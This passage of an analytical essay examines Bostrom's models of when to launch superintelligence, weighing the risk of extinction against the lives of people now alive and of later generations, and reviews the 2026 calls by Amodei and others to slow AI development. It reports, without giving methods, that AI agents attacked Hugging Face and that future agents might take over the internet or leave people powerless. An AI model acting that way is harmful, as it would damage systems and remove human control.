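which is more than the 40 years people can expect now. In the simplest model, this is just as good as a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives for 1,400 years. Bostrom himself notes that the risk in his model can stand for the expected share of people killed.

He replied that the simplest model shows when life expectancy rises but doesn't determine what is acceptable, and that the later models add some of the missing considerations. He also argued that deliberately killing people is different from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers are the same. The massacre would also leave people with extremely unequal lifespans, whereas a successful launch would benefit everyone.

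These are good reasons to think the massacre is worse than the launch. They don't fully answer the objection, because the later models also add up everyone's prospects. In the basic timing model, launching is optimal at a risk of 18.6%, and that risk counts the same as the certain deaths of about 1.5 billion people. Jones makes the same assumption but says many people would consider a 10% chance of extinction worse than the deaths of 10% of the population. If they are right, the tolerable risks in both papers are too high.

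In both models, death is also the worst possible outcome. Other readers worried that whoever controlled a superintelligence might use it to dominate or torment everyone else, perhaps for centuries. If a launch could lead to 1,400 years of life as bad as ordinary life is good, each percentage point of that risk would count against launching twice as much as a percentage point of extinction risk.

### Whether the cure would arrive and whom it would reach

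In Bostrom's models, everyone's risk of death falls as soon as a superintelligence is successfully launched. But medicines take years to test and longer to reach poor countries, as Bostrom himself notes when explaining why AI systems just short of AGI are unlikely to reduce death rates quickly. A superintelligence might find a cure much faster, but it might still have to run trials and build factories.

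A delay between the launch and the cure makes little difference on average. If the cure came 20 years after the launch, about 39% of people in the basic model would die before receiving it, but the limit on acceptable risk for launching now rather than never would fall only from 97% to about 95%. The delay would matter much more to the old, who have the strongest reason to hurry, because many of them would bear the risk of the launch and die before the cure arrived.

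Unequal access is a more serious problem. If the cure reached only a share s of the population and everyone else still had 40 years left, the condition would become

(1 − x) × [1,400s + 40(1 − s)] > 40

If 10% of people got the cure, the limit would be 77%, and if 1% did, it would be 25%. Even these limits are misleading, because the average life expectancy would rise only through the large gains of a few people. For someone with no chance of getting the cure, a launch that carried any risk would shorten life expectancy. Bostrom says that some countries and individuals may benefit more than others, but he treats most questions about who gets what as outside the paper's scope.

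### Longer lives without superintelligence

Scientists might learn to slow ageing without superintelligence, perhaps with the help of narrower AI systems. People alive now would then have a safer option to wait for. If ordinary medicine could give people 400 years, the highest risk worth accepting to launch superintelligence now rather than never would fall from 97% to 1 − 400/1,400, or 71%. The effect on the best delay before launch would be much larger. If the yearly risk of death were 1/400 and the danger from AI fell by 10% a year, the best delay would be about 24 years for a starting AI risk of 20%, and 32 years for one of 50%.

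Bostrom accepts that it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence if people had good reason to be confident that medicine would slow age-related decline by 90% within five years, since most people alive now could then expect to live that long. He adds that people might still want superintelligence eventually because it could make their lives better as well as longer.

Readers complained that Bostrom works out what such a medical breakthrough would change but never estimates how likely it is. This matters because his main results assume that the risk of death stays the same until the launch of superintelligence. Bostrom answered that progress in this kind of medicine has been slow so far, and that AI might speed it up before it becomes superintelligent. He took this as another reason to pause late, when AI could help most with medical research. But it is also a reason to build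 AI systems that specialise in medicine and to spend more on research into the biology of ageing now. If that work succeeded, people alive now could get much of what they might gain from superintelligence and have far less reason to hurry to build it.

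## When the living and later generations would choose different dates

Each year, a person alive now is much more likely to die than humanity is to go extinct, so someone who cares only about the species can wait much longer for a safe superintelligence than someone who cares only about the living. Bostrom leaves the impersonal side of the question for later work, but a small change to his timing model shows how far apart their preferred dates can be.

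### The best date if only survival counts

The calculation below adapts Bostrom's model and is not one of his results. Suppose that all that matters is whether humanity survives in the long run, and that a successful launch makes it permanently safe. Until then there is a background risk, b, the yearly chance of extinction from other causes. The chance that the launch itself kills everyone starts at p₀ and falls at a rate r, as before. If the launch happens after t years, humanity's chance of survival is

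S(t) = e^(−bt) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))

The first factor is the chance of lasting until the launch, and the second is the chance of surviving it. The best delay is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(r + b)/b]

by which time the risk from launching has fallen to b/(r + b).

If the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, and the background risk is 0.1% a year, the best delay is about 29 years, which lowers the launch risk to 0.9%. When only people alive now were counted, the same starting risk and rate of decline gave a delay of 0.7 years and a launch risk of 18.6%.

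| Years until launch | Chance that the launch kills everyone | Humanity's chance of survival | People alive now who die before the launch | Average years left for people alive now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 18.6% | 81% | 2% | 1,120 |
| 10 | 7.0% | 92% | 22% | 1,020 |
| 20 | 2.4% | 96% | 39% | 840 |
| 29 | 0.9% | 96% | 52% | 690 |
| 50 | 0.1% | 95% | 71% | 430 |

Waiting 29 years instead of 0.7 raises humanity's chance of survival by 15 percentage points, but about half of the people alive now die in the meantime. A year of waiting carries a 0.1% risk of extinction for the species and a 2.5% risk of death for the average living person. Those individual deaths don't lower humanity's chance of survival, because new people replace those who die.

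With the actual death rate instead of Bostrom's one in 40, the best delay for people alive now was about 11 years, which would put the two dates 18 years apart.

The background risk affects the best delay even more. For the species, that delay falls from 29 years to about 8 if the risk is 1% a year, because waiting is itself dangerous, and rises to about 51 years if the risk is 0.01% a year. Nobody knows which figure is closest to the true risk, and estimates by the economists Stern and Ng differ by at least a factor of ten.

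### What the calculation leaves out

The formula assumes that a successful launch ends all other dangers. If a launch only halved the background risk, the delay that gave humanity the longest expected future would be about 36 years. If it did not reduce that risk at all, there would be no reason to launch for the sake of survival.

It also assumes that safety work can keep removing a tenth of the remaining risk every year for three decades. If researchers ran out of ideas after ten years, with the risk at 7%, it would be best to launch then, because further waiting would only expose humanity to other dangers. The background risk might also change, since weaker AI systems could raise it by making biological weapons easier to produce, or lower it by helping to detect them.

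The formula also simplifies by using the same starting risk, p₀, for both groups. For later generations, p₀ should include takeovers that leave people alive but powerless. If this doubled their starting risk to 40%, their best delay would be about six and a half years longer. Finally, the formula treats every surviving future as equally good and assumes that someone can choose the date.

Bostrom cites a similar model that Binder published in 2021. It balances a *state risk*, which lasts as long as humanity remains vulnerable, against a *transition risk*, which people take once to escape that vulnerability. Binder's rule is to launch when the proportional growth rate of the chance of a safe launch is no higher than the background risk. With steady safety progress, this gives the same answer as the formula above. If the background risk never falls, the rule also implies that people should eventually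 launch however dangerous the system remains, because they would otherwise certainly die out.

The same reasoning explains why a government might launch advanced AI sooner than would be best for humanity. Suppose its leaders see a 1% chance each year that an enemy will destroy their country, and care only about their country's survival. They should launch once the risk of doing so has fallen to 8.7%. For a species with a background risk of 0.1%, the best threshold is 0.9%.

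### Bostrom's two answers in 2003

Bostrom had already seen that the two moral views disagree about speed. *Astronomical Waste* begins with a seemingly overwhelming case for hurrying. Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy, and by his most cautious estimate, each second of delay in settling the Virgo Supercluster means that more than ten trillion fewer people will ever live there.

But galaxies last for billions of years, while people can realistically change the date by only years or decades. He concluded that, on the impersonal view, lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. If the future lasts a billion years, one per cent of it is 10 million years.

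This is much longer than 29 years because it weighs only the chance of success against the time lost, and leaves out what might happen to humanity during the delay. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, ten years of waiting would cancel a one-percentage-point gain in safety, and hardly any species would last 10 million years. The 2003 result is a good reason to treat the lost time itself as trivial, but it doesn't show that people should wait for as long as safety keeps improving.

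Bostrom gave a different answer for someone who cares about existing people. If nobody alive would live long enough to benefit from settling space, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive. That would be a huge disaster, but comparable with poverty, hunger and disease. However, he thought it unwise to give less than a 1% probability to a breakthrough that would let some of them live far longer. Someone who cares about existing people should then care about speed as well as safety, because those people would not benefit if humanity settled space only after they had all died of old age. The 2026 paper develops this second answer without retracting the first.

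### Choosing between the two dates

Many people give some weight to both views. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that mixed views "might or might not" lead to one of his two answers, depending on what they add. The result also depends on how a person combines the two views.

One method is to measure outcomes in years of life and weight each view by how plausible it seems. In the table, if the wait is 29 years instead of 0.7, eight billion people lose about 430 years each, or 3.4 trillion years in total. If 10¹⁶ people could live after us for 100 years each, raising the chance of survival by 15 percentage points adds 1.5 × 10¹⁷ expected years. Someone only 1% confident in the total view would still count that gain as more than 400 times the loss. If only one trillion people would live after us, confidence in the total view would have to exceed about 23% to favor the later date. The result depends almost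 entirely on the assumed size of the future population, which is the feature that critics of longtermism distrust.

Another method weights the two views equally, however much is at stake under each. It scores dates under each view, giving 1 to that view's best date and 0 to the other's. The date with the highest combined score is about ten and a half years away, which would give humanity a 92% chance of survival and people alive now an average of another 1,010 years of life. This compromise works well because most of the gain in safety comes early, while people keep dying at a steady rate. But treating the stakes as equal is a moral choice, and someone who thinks trillions of lives depend on the outcome has little reason to accept it.

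Consent can't settle the matter either, because later generations can neither accept the risk nor refuse it. People alive now could vote on how much risk to take, as Häggström wants, but children can't vote, and almost a third of the people alive now are under 18. Since the young do best by waiting, adults who considered only their own lifespans would choose an earlier date than the whole living population would.

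Governments sometimes protect people who cannot vote, for example by storing nuclear waste so that it stays safe for thousands of years. The same duty gives them a reason to avoid leaving later generations powerless under AI systems, but not necessarily a reason to ensure that later generations exist.

The best argument for leaning towards the later date is that people who wait can still launch if they learn that the danger is small, whereas extinction is irreversible. This gives them a reason to wait even if they are unsure which moral view is right. Economists use similar reasoning about investments that a company cannot undo. Tan, in *The Suicide Region*, notes that the standard theory predicts delay when uncertainty is extreme, yet the United States and China are speeding up their investment in AI while acknowledging that it could cause a global catastrophe. Tan attributes this to a race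 in which a country that waits may lose to one that does not.

For a person who dies during the delay, though, the loss is just as permanent. A delay may also be hard to end. Bostrom gives the example of a swimmer who has decided to get into cold water but keeps putting it off, and people might likewise postpone the launch each time the date arrived. He also warns that a pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people less willing to pause when it would help. These are reasons to decide in advance what evidence would end a delay, and they weaken the argument from reversibility without defeating it.

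### Whether fear of extinction makes people less patient

Even people who would benefit from waiting may not want to pay for it. In *The Paradox of Doom*, the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner argue that a higher risk of extinction reduces the incentive to prevent it. Their model has two dangers: m, each person's yearly risk of ordinary death, and M, the yearly risk that everyone dies. A selfish person cares only about surviving to enjoy a future benefit, so a benefit t years away counts for

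(1 − m)ᵗ × (1 − M)ᵗ

as much as one today. For a parent who cares about descendants as much as about herself, in a family whose size stays constant, the first factor disappears, because a child can enjoy what the parent does not live to see. The second remains, since having children is no protection against the death of everyone.

If m is 2.5% and M is 0.1%, a benefit 30 years away counts for 45% of its value to the selfish person and 97% to the parent. These figures differ for the same reason the two launch dates do. If both people then learn that M is really 2%, the benefit falls to 26% for the selfish person and 55% for the parent. A project that costs $60 billion now and brings $100 billion of benefits in 30 years would have seemed worthwhile to the parent before the news, but not after.

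This result is theoretical, and Growiec and Prettner did not test it on real people. They also make an exception for people who believe that a particular measure will lower the risk of extinction, who can support the measure and become more patient again. Anyone who pays for prevention presumably expects it to work, so this exception covers most of the cases that matter here. The argument applies better to long-term projects such as schools and railways, or to safety research that people doubt will succeed. It is also a reason for warnings of extinction to come with a believable way to avoid it.

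### The calls for a slower pace in 2026

In 2026, growing fear of AI led some of the people building it to ask for more time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on companies to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face could have done catastrophic damage if they had been more capable. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over the internet.

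Amodei wrote that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. He had seen little point in the pause that other researchers proposed in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers of later ones. Bostrom likewise advises saving a pause for the stage when safety work is most productive.

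The essay begins with people alive now. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he himself survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but he also says society needs time to deliberate about the technology. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his condition that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies.

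The two moral views can agree on a delay of a year or two. At the present death rate, two years of delay would mean about 124 million deaths, some of which an earlier cure might have prevented. A 1% risk of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths among people alive now. The delay is therefore worthwhile for them if it lowers the risk by more than about 1.6 percentage points. It is worthwhile for the species if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.2 points, given a background risk of 0.1% a year. If the risk is 10% or more and Amodei is right that it would fall greatly, both views favour waiting. They would disagree later, once the remaining risk was a few per cent and another year of delay removed only a fraction of a point.

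The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind welcomed the proposal, but governments did not. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump refused to slow down, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Both responses appeal to a nation's interests, which may differ from those of its living citizens and those of later generations.

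Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should set its own speed. He points out that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. This is a good reason to want someone else to set and enforce the limits, but it doesn't show that the limits are unnecessary.

### What had changed by December 2026

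Some of what Amodei proposed has happened. Since mid-October, six METR researchers have had much the same access to Anthropic's new models as employees, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. But Anthropic and OpenAI both continued to release leading models. *Страх от загуба на контрол*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Actualno, reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November.

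Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, proposes a law that would require companies to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit independent evaluators. The law would also limit how fast AI can improve itself, by making companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own, and has put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Amodei still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable.

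The forecaster Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates how much time these measures would gain. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gives these median figures:

| Measure | Delay |
|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days' wait, required by law | About 2 months until AI can do all AI research; 3.5 to 5 months until it can do nearly all office work |
| 14 days' wait, if Anthropic keeps to it throughout | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks |
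| Training put off by six weeks | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities arrive, probably a slight underestimate |

The estimates come from an uncertain model of how AI will speed up its own development. Even if the estimates are several times too low, Anthropic's voluntary steps would add much less than a year of delay. The steps may still be useful as practice for longer delays.

Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, which is closer to the 29 years of the survival calculation than to Amodei's request. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks failed, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without falling behind. His plan depends on cooperation from both governments, which rejected the milder proposal in September but have since agreed to hold talks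 on AI.

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further and ban superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Casar says he wants to outlaw AI too powerful for humans to control, which would protect later generations as well as people alive now. A permanent ban would deny the living any cures that only a superintelligence could find. It would also leave humanity exposed to the background risk. If that risk were 0.1% a year, humanity would survive about 1,000 more years on average. But a later Congress could repeal the law, so the bill might produce only a long delay.

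None of these proposals had become law by the start of December. Punto Informatico suggests that the Democratic majority in the next Congress may improve the chances of a law, but Trump could veto it.
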